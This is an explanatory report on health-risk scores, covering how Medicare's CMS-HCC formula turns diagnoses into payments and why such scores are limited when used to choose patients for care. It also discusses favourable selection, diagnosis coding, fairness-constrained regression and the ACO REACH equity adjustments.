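# Health-Risk Scores in Finance and in Care: Appropriate Uses and the Role of Human Oversight

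## What a health-risk score is and how it is computed

A health-risk score is a number that predicts how much health care a person will use, or what that care will cost, usually over the coming year. Insurers, hospital groups and governments compute these scores for whole populations, mostly from past bills from doctors and hospitals. The usual scale puts the average person at 1.0, so someone with a score of 2.0 is expected to cost about twice the average. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, uses the best-known American score to set what it pays private health plans. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scores of this kind affected payments for at least 65 million Americans in 2024, across Medicare's private plans, its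 contracts with groups of doctors and hospitals, and the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges.

Actuaries built these scores to answer financial questions, such as how large next year's budget should be or how much more a plan with sicker members should receive. Many insurers and health systems also use them to choose patients for extra help from nurses and doctors, starting with those whose expected costs are highest. This raises the questions of whether a number built to forecast spending may also decide who gets extra care and, if it does, what a person must add. Both answers depend on what goes into the number, so we first define a few terms and then explain how it is computed.

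Claims data are the bills that providers send to insurers, with diagnosis and procedure codes, drugs, dates and amounts. Analysts use these data to compute a risk score, which is a prediction of a particular outcome. In machine learning, the outcome a model is trained to predict is called its label, and for most risk scores the label is next year's cost. A model is accurate if it predicts its label well. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of how ill a person is, or how much help she needs, is making a further assumption that the calculation does not support.

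Risk adjustment means changing the payment to a health plan or provider according to how costly its members are likely to be. Without it, plans would lose money by enrolling many sick people and profit by avoiding them. Care management is a programme in which nurses, doctors or social workers give selected patients extra attention and coordinate their care, for example by phoning after a hospital stay or sorting out confusing prescriptions. Human oversight means review by a person who has the information, time and authority to change the decision that would otherwise follow from the score. A nurse who has one minute per name on a ranked list and no power to reorder it does not meet this definition.

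### From a year of bills to one number

Medicare's risk-score formula is the easiest to examine because Medicare publishes its numbers to three decimal places. The formula is called CMS-HCC, after the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the Hierarchical Condition Categories into which CMS sorts diagnoses. The current version, version 28, has 115 categories. CMS phased it in from 2024, applied it in full for 2026, and will keep it for 2027.

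Computing a health-risk score begins with a patient's diagnoses from one calendar year. Whenever the patient sees a doctor or enters hospital, the resulting claim carries one or more codes from ICD-10, the international catalogue of diseases, and CMS collects these codes. Under CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), a diagnosis counts only if it comes from a claim or from encounter data, the visit records that private plans submit. Diagnoses from audio-only appointments no longer count. Diagnoses that a plan took from a medical chart without linking them to a visit no longer count either, unless the patient has just switched insurers.

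The next step is to group the diagnosis codes into payment categories. ICD-10 has tens of thousands of codes, but only a little more than 10% fall into a payment category, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). The rest, such as the code for a urinary tract infection, don't affect the score. Within a family of related conditions, CMS counts only the most severe category, which is why the system is called "hierarchical." A patient whose claims mention both mild and severe dementia gets credit for severe dementia alone. The result is a short list of yes-or-no entries for a year's medical history, often all no. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 47% of people in the largest group CMS scores (those aged 65 or over who live at home and have no Medicaid coverage) fall into no category, so their scores depend only on age and sex.

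The weights come from linear regression, an old and transparent method. Picture a table with one row for each person in traditional Medicare, the branch of the programme that pays doctors and hospitals bill by bill. The columns hold ones and zeros: a column for each band of age and sex, one for each condition category, a few more for combinations. At the end of the row stands the amount Medicare spent on that person in the *following* year. The regression finds one dollar amount per column, such that the amounts that apply to each person add up as closely as possible to what that person went on to cost. ("As closely as possible" here means the smallest total of squared errors over the whole table.)

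CMS then converts dollars into weights by dividing each amount by average predicted spending per person. The divisor in version 28 is $10,402.34, according to the announcement of the 2024 payment rates (CMS, 2023). A weight of 0.360 for heart failure therefore represents about $3,745 in extra spending over the next year associated with having heart failure on one's record, other entries being equal. This figure is a difference between averages and is not based on the price of a course of treatment or a measurement of how ill the patients were.

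CMS also adjusts the regression results. It sets negative values to zero, so no diagnosis can lower a score, and it requires some categories to share a weight. The insurer GuideWell, in a summary of the version 28 changes, lists the diabetes categories among these, so diabetes with severe acute complications gets the same weight as diabetes with no complications. That may be sensible for payment, but the weights would not help a nurse identify which diabetic patients have severe complications.

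The weights are based on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, according to a CMS fact sheet. CMS proposed to refit the model for 2027 on data from 2023 and 2024, but withdrew the plan. Patil and Schmidt, in an analysis for Georgetown University, quote CMS as saying it did so to "allow the MA market more time to adjust" (MA is Medicare Advantage, the private-plan branch of Medicare). The 2027 score will therefore still reflect what illnesses cost before the pandemic. CMS concedes that "payment accuracy declines the longer a model ages", but maintains that this one is still accurate enough.

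The abandoned refit showed that a condition's weight depends on the price of treatment as well as on patients' health. In 2024 Medicare spent heavily on skin substitutes, products for covering wounds, for only about 56,000 patients. With that spending in the data, the weights for skin conditions were 42.9% higher than in the current version. When CMS reran the regression with the price of skin substitutes cut by 90%, the increase was only 9.5%. Both runs used the same patients with the same wounds, so the price of skin substitutes accounted for most of the increase.

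With the weights in hand, the computation for one person is addition:

*score = demographic weight + sum of condition weights + interaction weights*

*payment = score × base rate*

The interaction weights apply to certain pairs of conditions that cost more together than separately. Version 28 also has a term for people with many conditions. For people over 65 who live at home without Medicaid, this term starts at 0.050 with five condition categories and reaches 0.728 with ten.

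### A worked example: a woman of 72

This example uses an invented 72-year-old woman who lives at home, has no Medicaid coverage and first qualified for Medicare by age. During the year, her doctors submit one claim for type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar (code E11.65) and another for high blood pressure with heart failure (I11.0). AAFP gives both as examples of codes that count towards payment. Her heart failure is neither acute nor end-stage. The weights below were published by CMS, and the dollar column shows each weight multiplied by $10,402.34.

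| Item | Weight | Predicted spending |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 70–74 | 0.395 | $4,109 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | $1,727 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | $3,745 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | $1,165 |
| **Total** | **1.033** | **$10,746** |

Her score is 1.033, or 3% above the average. It isn't higher, despite her two serious chronic diseases, because the average Medicare member is also old and a few very expensive conditions pull the mean up. The weight for cancer that has spread to the lung, liver or brain, for example, is 4.209, more than four times her entire score.

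To turn the score into a payment one needs the base rate. Shenfeld and colleagues give it as $12,963 for 2024, citing Medicare's ratebook, which would make the payment 1.033 × $12,963, or about $13,391 for the year. It's best to treat that as an illustration. Medicare sets its rates county by county and adjusts them for plan quality, so no single national figure decides what a given plan receives. For comparison, CMS projected the average cost of a person in traditional Medicare in 2024, leaving aside end-stage kidney disease, at $1,105.10 a month. That comes to $13,261 a year, about 2% above the $12,963. And 2024 was a transitional year in which version 28 supplied only 33% of each person's score, with the previous version supplying the other 67%. (The $10,402.34 is a different thing again: it belongs to the data behind the weights and has no role as a payment rate.)

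CMS makes two more corrections to the sum before using it to set the payment. Scores in traditional Medicare rise over time, so CMS divides each one by a normalization factor that brings the average back to 1.0. It then deducts a percentage because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does for comparable people. For 2027, CMS has set the factor at 1.079 and the deduction at 5.90%. The woman's 1.033 becomes 0.957 after the first step and 0.901 after the second. The corrections move her score from slightly above average to about 10% below it, though her health has not changed. Anyone who compares scores from different years, or a raw score with a payment score, should check which corrections each one includes.

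Her score also depends on her circumstances, because CMS fits separate weights for separate groups. If she had full Medicaid benefits, the same age and the same two diseases would add up to 1.281. If she lived long-term in an institution such as a nursing home, they would add up to 1.825. Most of that would come from her age and sex (1.119), since heart failure adds less for people in institutions than for people living at home. The weight for a disease therefore depends on which people the analysts compared to estimate it.

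A newcomer without twelve months of the relevant Medicare coverage in the year of data collection has no usable history, so CMS scores her on age, sex and a few facts about her eligibility. A 72-year-old woman in that position gets 0.694 whatever her health. Her score has the same three-decimal format as any other, and it is reasonable for budgeting across thousands of newcomers, but it doesn't describe her own health.

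### Other scores and other labels

The CMS-HCC score is prospective, meaning that it uses one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. A concurrent score, like the one used for risk adjustment on the Affordable Care Act's exchanges, uses a year's diagnoses to account for spending in that same year. The difference is clearest for sudden events such as a hip fracture. Medicare's prospective model gives a hip fracture a weight of 0.467, or about $4,900, which covers spending in the year after the fracture and mostly excludes the operation itself. A concurrent model would include the operation, so the weight would be far higher. Concurrent scores suit backward-looking questions, such as whether one clinic's patients cost more than another's because they were sicker. They are less useful for choosing patients, because a high score may mean only that something expensive has already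 happened.

Labels also vary, though cost is the most common. In *Predicting the Financial Risks of Seriously Ill Patients*, Levine, Adams and colleagues (2011) surveyed the tools then in use in the United States and found several that predicted something else. The Probability of Repeat Admissions estimated the risk of a return to hospital from a questionnaire. An algorithm from Oregon Health & Science University predicted death or hospital admission from claims and a questionnaire. The Vulnerable Elders Survey, thirteen questions that an office assistant can ask, predicted death or functional decline (the loss of the ability to manage daily life). In a national sample, 32% of older people scored 3 or more on it, and their risk of death or decline was four times that of the others.

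These labels identify different people. A man who is losing the ability to dress and cook may cost very little next year, while a woman with a planned joint replacement will cost a lot and then recover. Levine and colleagues warned that the Vulnerable Elders Survey might not suit care management because it finds people at risk of decline and death, whereas the programmes were looking for people at risk of hospital admission or other costly care. One could ask why extra care should go to people who will be costly rather than people who are declining. Somebody has to choose the label before any computation starts, and that choice does much to determine who gets help.

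Four commercial families account for many of the scores that American insurers and health systems buy. All of them work mainly from claims.

- DxCG starts from age, sex and diagnoses. It is a close relative of the Medicare formula, which grew out of the same Diagnostic Cost Groups with new weights.
- The Johns Hopkins ACG system (Adjusted Clinical Groups) also starts from age, sex and diagnoses, but it sorts people by their overall pattern of illness where Medicare adds up single diseases.
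- Milliman, an actuarial firm, sells MARA (Milliman Advanced Risk Adjusters) in versions that take diagnoses, pharmacy claims or both, some with earlier spending as a further input.
- Impact Pro, from the company now called Optum, leans on past costs and past use of services. Levine and colleagues gave its purpose as support for care management, where they described ACG and the Diagnostic Cost Groups as predictors of utilisation.

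Health-risk scores differ most in whether they use past spending. In the studies that Levine and colleagues reviewed, tools that used only age, sex and similar facts explained between 3.1% and 9.0% of the variation in people's costs, while tools that used only previous costs explained between 27.2% and 35.4%. Medicare leaves past spending out of its payment formula because a plan that spent more this year would then collect more next year. An insurer that only wants to rank its members does not have this problem and can include past spending, but the score then reproduces past disparities, including low spending on people who had trouble getting care.

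Newer methods keep the same inputs and outcome but change how the score is computed. Shenfeld and colleagues built a machine-learning model, Franklin, using the same information as Medicare's formula: age, sex and diagnosis codes from 2018, with spending in 2019 as the outcome. Franklin replaces the formula's 115 expert-defined categories with 250 clusters of diagnosis codes, formed automatically from codes that tend to occur together. It also replaces the sum of weights with a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Almost every code now contributes to the score, so people of the same age and sex who have no HCC category no longer all get the same score. Franklin ranked people by future cost much more accurately than the existing formula did, but it still predicts cost from claims and can't account for facts the claims don't contain.

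### What claims cannot contain

The most basic gap is illness that nobody has diagnosed or billed for. Suppose the invented woman has put her breathlessness down to age and hasn't mentioned it to a doctor. Her heart is as weak as before, but her score no longer includes the heart failure and interaction weights. It falls from 1.033 to 0.561, and her predicted spending falls by about $4,900. If she avoids doctors altogether for the year, the diabetes weight disappears too, and her score is 0.395, the same as a healthy woman her age. This error makes the people with the least contact with medicine look the healthiest.

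Some care never generates an insurance claim. When CMS asked for views on measuring vaccination from electronic records, commenters pointed out that people can get vaccines in community settings with or without one. Claims data also omit care at free clinics and drugs bought for cash. Claims contain codes but seldom measurements. The code E11.65 records that the woman's blood sugar was too high, but it would be the same whether her last reading was slightly raised or alarming.

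Claims also leave out most of a patient's daily functioning, such as whether she can wash, cook, get to the toilet at night or manage her own pills. A claim for a wheelchair or a home nurse gives a hint, but only once somebody has ordered one. Medicare's own practice shows how hard it is to measure functioning from claims. For certain plans that serve frail people, CMS adds a frailty adjustment to the risk score, and it estimated the 2024 adjustment from members' answers to a health survey. The Vulnerable Elders Survey also relies on people's own answers. Levine and colleagues list among its advantages that it does not depend on administrative data or on a provider's ability to detect a condition, but they also note that the frailest people are the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

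Medical records also capture home circumstances poorly. ICD-10 has codes for homelessness and for living alone, but clinicians rarely enter them, so a record without these codes doesn't show that a patient has housing or lives with others. Levine and colleagues name missing psychosocial information as a significant limitation of both main types of tool, those based on diagnoses and those based on past use of care. CMS planned to ask plan members whether they had unstable housing or lacked food or transport.

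Claims also don't record what the patient wants. Doctors can bill Medicare for a conversation about future care, so a claim may show that the conversation took place, but what she said would be in the doctor's notes, if anywhere. Billing forms have no box for whether she would welcome a weekly call from a nurse or find it an intrusion, or whether she would rather stay out of hospital even at some risk to her life.

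Finally, scores lag behind events because they are computed from bills, which take weeks to reach the insurer and clear. Medicare's payment formula has a longer delay by design. It bases 2027 scores on diagnoses from 2026, so a stroke in January 2027 has no effect until the 2028 score. Insurers that rank patients for care management can update their lists more often, but the lists still miss the most recent weeks, which are often when a patient's situation has changed. If the woman relied on her husband to drive her to the clinic and sort her tablets, and he dies in March, her score in April will be the same as it was in February.

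A person who talks to her can fill most of these gaps, and this seems to help even with forecasting. Levine and colleagues concluded that a claims-based tool combined with input from the patient's doctor and care team was often the most reliable predictor of future costs. For patients who might need palliative care, they also suggested asking the clinician, "Would you be surprised if this patient died in the next twelve months?"

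## Budgets and payment: where scores work and what they distort

A forecast can be far off for every member of a group and still be close to the group's actual total. Finance departments depend on this, and it is the main reason a score too imprecise to describe one patient can be good enough for a budget.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 people, and its predictions of each person's annual spending have errors with a standard deviation of $20,000. These figures are invented, but the error is about the right size. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, examined 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare, whose spending averaged $8,345 a year with a standard deviation of $18,581. Predictions based on risk scores have errors with a standard deviation only a little smaller than that.

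Now assume that the errors are independent, so that a surprise for one member makes a surprise for another no more likely. One man has an unplanned heart operation, a woman with the same score stays well, and the two errors partly cancel. The error on the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of people:

*error of the average = error for one person ÷ √(number of people)*

Averaging over 10,000 members divides the error by 100, the square root of 10,000, so an error of $20,000 per person becomes $200 on the average. If members cost $8,345 each, the insurer plans for about $83 million, and the true total will fall within $2 million of that in roughly two years out of three. That margin is 2.4% of the budget, which most finance directors could accept.

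Pooling does nothing for an error that runs in the same direction for everyone in a group. Suppose the score also underpredicts by $500 for each member of some group, for whatever reason:

| People in the group | Random error of the average | Systematic error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $500 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $500 |
| 1,000,000 | $20 | $500 |

The $500 shortfall is undetectable for one person, but across 10,000 people it totals $5 million, two and a half times the random error. Enlarging the group only makes the shortfall more certain. Pooling also fails to cancel out shocks that push many people's costs the same way in the same year, such as a pandemic or a jump in the price of one product, like skin substitutes in Medicare.

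Smaller groups also have less protection from chance. Accountable care organisations (ACOs) are groups of doctors and hospitals that are responsible for the total cost of their Medicare patients and keep part of any savings against a spending target called a benchmark. In this example, an ACO with 5,000 patients, the usual minimum, would have a random error of about $283 on the average. Medicare's largest ACO programme, the Shared Savings Program, makes some allowance for chance. According to the *ACO Comparison Chart* (2026) from NAACOS, an association of ACOs, an ACO of 5,000 patients in the entry-level tracks must generally beat its benchmark by 3.9% to earn its full share of the savings, while one with 60,000 or more needs only 2%.

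### Three measures of accuracy

The measure that analysts quote most often is R-squared, the share of the variation in people's costs that a model accounts for:

*R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average cost)*

R-squared measures how much of the difference in cost between members a risk score explains. A model that predicts the average cost for everybody scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Medicare's formula scores between 0.11 and 0.13, depending on the sample. A finance team can use R-squared to judge how much room a plan still has to profit by attracting members who cost less than predicted. Because R-squared squares every error, a few extremely expensive patients dominate the result.

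R-squared is also nearly useless for detecting unfairness to a group. If a formula underpredicts spending by $500 per person for a tenth of its members, fully correcting that error would raise R-squared by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, given the spread in spending that Reitsma and colleagues found.

Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) compares two orderings of the same people, one by predicted cost and one by actual cost. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores dollar amounts, so a model that doubled everyone's predicted cost would keep the same rank correlation but make the budget badly wrong. The measure suits a team that wants to find its lowest-cost or highest-cost members.

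The predictive ratio is the most direct check on a score used for budgets and payment. It is a group's predicted cost divided by its actual cost, so a ratio of 1.10 means that payments based on the score would exceed the group's costs by 10%. CMS adjusts its formula until the ratio is close to 1 in each tenth of members ranked by predicted cost. Shenfeld and colleagues observe, however, that analysts can calibrate any risk-adjustment model this way, and that the ratio can be 1 in every tenth even when there are large errors for groups that cut across the tenths, such as people of one race or region.

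### A better forecast of spending, and who would lose by it

Franklin, the machine-learning model that Shenfeld and colleagues built from the same inputs as Medicare's formula, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The researchers drew a random 20% sample of traditional Medicare and kept about 4.2 million people aged 65 or over who lived at home and had neither Medicaid nor end-stage kidney disease. They excluded people who died, but including them gave similar results. They used one part of the sample to learn which diagnosis codes occur together, a second to build the model, a third to tune it, and the remaining 851,441 people to test it.

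| Measure, on the test group | Medicare's formula | Franklin |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the logarithm of cost | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Rank correlation | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| R² of cost in dollars | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| Average size of the error | $7,409 | $7,223 |
| Share of the cheapest fifth correctly identified | 35% | 60% |
| Share of the most expensive fifth correctly identified | 44% | 47% |

Shenfeld and colleagues call Franklin three times more accurate, which is true on the logarithmic scale used in the first row. On that scale, mistaking $100 for $200 counts as much as mistaking $10,000 for $20,000, so small bills carry far more weight than they do in a budget. The test also favours Franklin because they trained it on the logarithm of cost, whereas Medicare's formula predicts dollars and they had to rescale it for the comparison. Their defence of the logarithmic scale is reasonable, because a few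 huge bills that no model could foresee dominate the dollar version of R-squared. If costs follow the usual skewed pattern, the logarithmic version also measures how quickly a group's predictive ratio settles near 1 as the group grows.

But Medicare pays in dollars, and the gain in dollars is small. The error that remains after prediction is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so raising R² from 0.110 to 0.121 would cut the $200 error in the pooling example to about $199. Expensive years usually involve a hospital stay, and diagnosis codes don't show which people with a given set of diagnoses will be hospitalized in a given year.

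Franklin does much better than Medicare's formula among low-cost members. In the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, the middle half of actual costs spanned $437 under Franklin and $1,881 under Medicare's formula. In the top tenth, the spans were almost the same, at $21,721 and $22,131. For people with no condition category, whom Medicare scores on age and sex alone, the rank correlation was 0.08 under Medicare's formula and 0.59 under Franklin.

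Black and Hispanic people are overrepresented among these low-cost members. The next table shows the share of each group in the lowest tenth of costs.

| Group | Predicted by Medicare's formula | Predicted by Franklin | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.1% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.2% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| White | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Franklin's spending forecast is almost exactly right here, but it could still move money away from people who have had too little care. Two men of 72 might both have no diagnosis in a payment category. One sees his doctor regularly and will cost Medicare $3,000 next year. The other lives far from a clinic, puts off appointments and will cost $300. Medicare's formula predicts the same amount for both, say $1,650. Both predictions are wrong, but the second man's plan receives $1,350 more than he will use, and could spend it on finding out what he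 needs. A model that draws on every code in the record can separate the two men and predict something near $300 for the second, which is more accurate but leaves his plan without the extra money.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that minority patients tend to have lower spending than white patients at similar levels of clinical risk, so a correct prediction of low spending doesn't show that a patient is healthy. They did not work out how plans would respond to the changed payments, and their sample excludes people who also have Medicaid, for whom the results might differ. CMS may have to face the question soon. NAACOS lists "AI-inferred" risk adjustment among the plans for LEAD, an ACO programme that begins in January 2027. The new adjustment would have a trial run in 2028, be blended with the existing score in 2029 and be fully in use in 2031.

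### Selection of profitable members

One might think that the financial use of scores is harmless because it only moves money between institutions. Medicare Advantage is the largest test of that idea. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that Medicare will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026. That is $76 billion, or 14%, more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. MedPAC attributes $57 billion of the excess to favourable selection and $22 billion to more intensive recording of diagnoses. (The two sum to $79 billion because, without them, plans would have cost Medicare about $3 billion less than the traditional programme.)

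Favourable selection means that the people who join private plans tend to be those whose scores overpredict their costs. Suppose two people have the same score, and Medicare would pay a private plan $12,000 for each. One will cost $8,000 and the other $16,000, so the formula is right on average. If the first joins a private plan and the second stays in traditional Medicare, Medicare pays $12,000 plus $16,000, or $28,000, for two people who would have cost it $24,000 in traditional Medicare. The formula's errors no longer cancel, because who joins is related to those errors.

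This can happen even if plans do nothing underhand. MedPAC mentions that some people use less care than others in the same health, and that plans' rules may deter people who expect to need a lot of care. For instance, people who like to choose their own specialists may avoid a plan with a restricted network.

The size of the effect is in dispute because nobody can observe what a plan's members would have cost in traditional Medicare. MedPAC starts with people who switched into a private plan and compares their earlier spending with that of people who stayed, adjusting for risk scores. In *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026) object that switchers make up only about a third of plan members. They estimated costs for the rest from the plans' own visit records and found that selection raised payments by 4.9% to 5.8% in 2020–2022,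 compared with 8.2% to 8.8% in their attempt to replicate MedPAC's method. All of them work for Humana, an insurer that sells these plans. They also cite a University of Southern California estimate of 14.4%, well above MedPAC's 10% for 2022. MedPAC projects an effect of 11%, or $57 billion, for 2026. On that basis, even a 5% effect would be about $26 billion a year.

A more accurate score should help, because it leaves plans less error to profit from. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated this by assuming that people whose costs are overpredicted are somewhat more likely to join a plan. With weak selection, Franklin cut Medicare's overpayment from $110 to $87 per plan member per year. With stronger selection, the overpayment fell from $510 to $427. The paper gives the second reduction as $99 and seems to base its top savings estimate, $3.25 billion a year, on that figure. The difference is actually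 $83, which would save about $2.7 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues call the simulation suggestive at best, but taken at face value, it implies that most of the overpayment would remain even with a much better model.

### The incentive to record more diagnoses

For the hypothetical 72-year-old woman, a recorded diagnosis of heart failure raised predicted spending by about $4,900. A private plan therefore gains when someone records her heart failure, whether or not anyone treats it. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to list every condition because most of their income depends on the services they provide. The formula's weights come from traditional Medicare's less complete records, but Medicare applies them to the private plans' fuller ones.

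MedPAC estimates that plan members' scores were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It projects a gap of about 10% for 2026, or about 4% after the standard 5.9% deduction. More complete records and fraudulent records each explain part of the gap, but MedPAC says it often cannot separate the causes with the available data.

The gap has narrowed mainly because version 28 of the formula dropped or limited the diagnoses most open to this practice. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, applied the old and new versions to 2021 data and found that scores were 5.8% lower under the new one, though the change varied widely among insurers. CMS applies the same deduction to every plan despite such differences. In 2024, 16% of plan members were in plans with less extra coding than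 the deduction assumes, so it took too much from those plans. Eight insurers averaged more than 20% above traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain.

The estimates conflict here too. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the remaining effect of coding at only 1.5% to 2%. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, explain that the CMS analysts applied version 28 to records from 2022, before insurers had any reason to adapt to it. If insurers now look harder for the diagnoses that still count, the reform will have a smaller effect than the analysis implies. MedPAC (2026) uses what it describes as a "demographic estimate of coding intensity". If plan members really were sicker than their demographic profile suggests, this method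 would wrongly count the difference as coding.

CMS expects the practice to continue. Its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) projects that coding trends will raise plan members' scores by 2.50% in 2027, while excluding most diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews will lower payments by 1.53%. CMS kept the deduction at 5.9%, the legal minimum. It may impose a larger one but, according to MedPAC, never has. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, written before the final decision, says the deduction is probably too small to offset the difference in coding. But CMS also faces political pressure to pay plans more. Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* reports that CMS received nearly 47,000 comments, a record, after it proposed an average increase of 0.09%. The final increase was 2.48%, or more than $13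 billion.

Medicare members pay for these distortions through their premiums, which MedPAC estimates will be about $175 higher per person in 2026 because of the higher payments to plans. This includes people in traditional Medicare, who get nothing in return. Plan members get lower charges and extras such as dental and eye care, which Medicare funds with rebates averaging $2,660 per member. This is an odd way to distribute benefits, even if one defends it as a hidden but popular subsidy, because the amount depends partly on how thoroughly an insurer searches its records. Searching records also takes clinical time, and one of CMS's goals for risk adjustment in ACOs is to move providers' resources away from coding.

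### Payments based on past underuse

Reitsma and colleagues tested a close copy of the previous version of Medicare's formula, and their first result suggests that it overpays for groups that have had trouble getting care. One would expect it to underpay for them, because it learns from past spending. The table compares the formula's predictions for each group with what Medicare actually spent. The predictive ratios are calculated from their figures.

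| Group | Actual spending | Predicted minus actual | Predictive ratio | Further payment to reach the fairness target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | 0.95 | $300 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | 1.26 | $604 |
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | 1.09 | $518 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | 1.17 | $513 |
| White | $8,557 | −$129 | 0.98 | none |

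Medicare's formula overpredicts spending for Asian, Black and Hispanic members because its weights reflect mostly white patients' use of care, so the predictions include care that these members did not receive. At least for people over 65 without Medicaid, the formula therefore pays more for these groups than they currently cost.

The last column instead shows what members of each group would have cost if they had used care as white members do. Reitsma and colleagues fitted a regression to white members alone, using age, sex, county, original disability and the number of diagnosed conditions, and applied it to everyone else. Black members actually cost $7,734 on average, the existing formula predicts $8,425, and the estimate based on white members' patterns of use is $8,943. By this standard, the formula already closes 57% of the gap between actual cost and the estimate for Black members,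 68% for Hispanic members and 71% for Asian members. The remaining gap is past underuse of care that Medicare carries forward into payment.

The standard counts only diagnosed conditions, so a group with many undiagnosed illnesses looks healthier than it is. Reitsma and colleagues think their targets are probably too low for that reason. For American Indian and Alaska Native members, the target would still leave payment $148 below the cost of their care. White patients' use of care is a convenient benchmark, but no one has shown that it is the right amount.

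### Building fairness into the regression

Reitsma and colleagues tried two ways of reaching the targets. Constrained regression keeps Medicare's method but adds conditions that the answer must satisfy:

*minimise the sum of squared errors, such that average predicted cost − average actual cost = target, for each chosen group, and total predicted cost = total actual cost*

Analysts use race only when they fit the weights. The finished formula still scores a person on age, sex, county and diagnoses, but gives more weight to conditions that are especially common in the chosen groups. The median change in a condition's weight was a cut of $14, and half of the changes lay between a cut of $68 and a rise of $30. A white patient with one of the favoured conditions also benefits, and high-poverty counties receive more of the money than under the second method.

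The second method, postprocessing, keeps the weights unchanged but adds a fixed sum to the predictions for members of the chosen groups and subtracts a fixed sum from those for white members. This is simpler, but it makes payment depend explicitly on a person's recorded race. Some of Medicare's race data are guesses, because an algorithm fills in what people have not reported.

Neither method reduced accuracy much. The baseline formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, with an average error of $8,359. With the targets above, constrained regression explained 12.6% and raised the average error by $21, while postprocessing explained 12.7% and raised it by $8. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because R-squared hardly responds to errors of a few hundred dollars per person, but it does answer the objection that fairness would ruin the forecast.

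If total spending stays fixed, higher payments for some members mean lower payments for others. By the study's figures, postprocessing would take about $68 a year from the payment for each white member, whose payments already fall $129 short of their costs. If the government added new money instead, Reitsma and colleagues estimate that Medicare Advantage spending would rise by less than 2% (2% of 2026 payments is about $12 billion). The idea has a precedent in the Netherlands, where constrained regression protects payments for people with several chronic illnesses.

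None of this ensures that a plan would spend the extra money on the members for whom it was paid. Reitsma and colleagues did not study how insurers would respond, and they say a real policy would need a way to check that the money goes toward addressing the causes of the disparity.

### Raising payment for deprived areas

Medicare has tried a simpler remedy in ACO REACH (Realizing Equity, Access, and Community Health), a programme that runs from 2023 to the end of 2026. A benchmark based on past spending gives an ACO little reason to take on people who have had too little care, because spending on the care they missed counts against it. CMS raised the benchmark for some patients and lowered it for others, saying that it wanted to remove this disincentive and draw ACOs into underserved areas.

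The first version ranked patients by how deprived their neighbourhood was, with extra points for those who also had Medicaid. An ACO received $30 a month for each patient in the most deprived tenth and lost $6 for each patient in the least deprived half, according to the commentary *Biden administration first attempt to use social risk to adjust health care*. If patients were spread evenly over the tenths, the payments and deductions would cancel out. The commentary criticised the neighbourhood measure, the Area Deprivation Index, on technical grounds. CMS revised the scheme for 2024. RevCycleIntelligence reports new amounts of $30, $20 and $10 for the three most deprived tenths, nothing for the next four and a deduction of $10 for the last three. The new measure also took account of low-income subsidies and ranked neighbourhoods within their own state, to find poor people in expensive areas.

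The top payment is $360 a year, in the same range as the targets that Reitsma and colleagues calculated. But the programme had smaller shares of the intended patients than traditional Medicare as a whole, according to *Year 1 of Medicare's Accountable Care Organization Realizing Equity, Access, and Community Health Model* (Hammond, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Black people made up 5.9% of REACH's roughly 2 million patients, compared with 8.2% in traditional Medicare. Rural residents made up 3.9%, compared with 8.4%, and people with Medicaid 15.1%, compared with 15.8%. REACH's Medicaid share was still higher than the Shared Savings Program's 12.6%.

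One year is a short trial, and 64% of the ACOs had moved from an earlier programme that lacked this adjustment, bringing their existing patients. Still, $360 a year was evidently not enough to attract many new practices quickly. Hammond and colleagues suggest that clinics in poor areas may need money up front to join, since a higher benchmark pays out only after an ACO has enrolled and saved money.

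The coding problem also arose in this programme. REACH patients had less social disadvantage than Medicare members in general but more recorded chronic illness. That may be because Medicare assigns people to an ACO when they visit its doctors, and sick people visit more. Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility of excessive coding. CMS already limited the growth of most ACOs' scores to 3%, and for 2026 it added a second 3% limit reaching back to 2019. It did so because some ACOs' scores had grown a great deal in the early years, according to CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update*. Such limits restrain exaggeration, but they also withhold money from ACOs whose patients really have become sicker.

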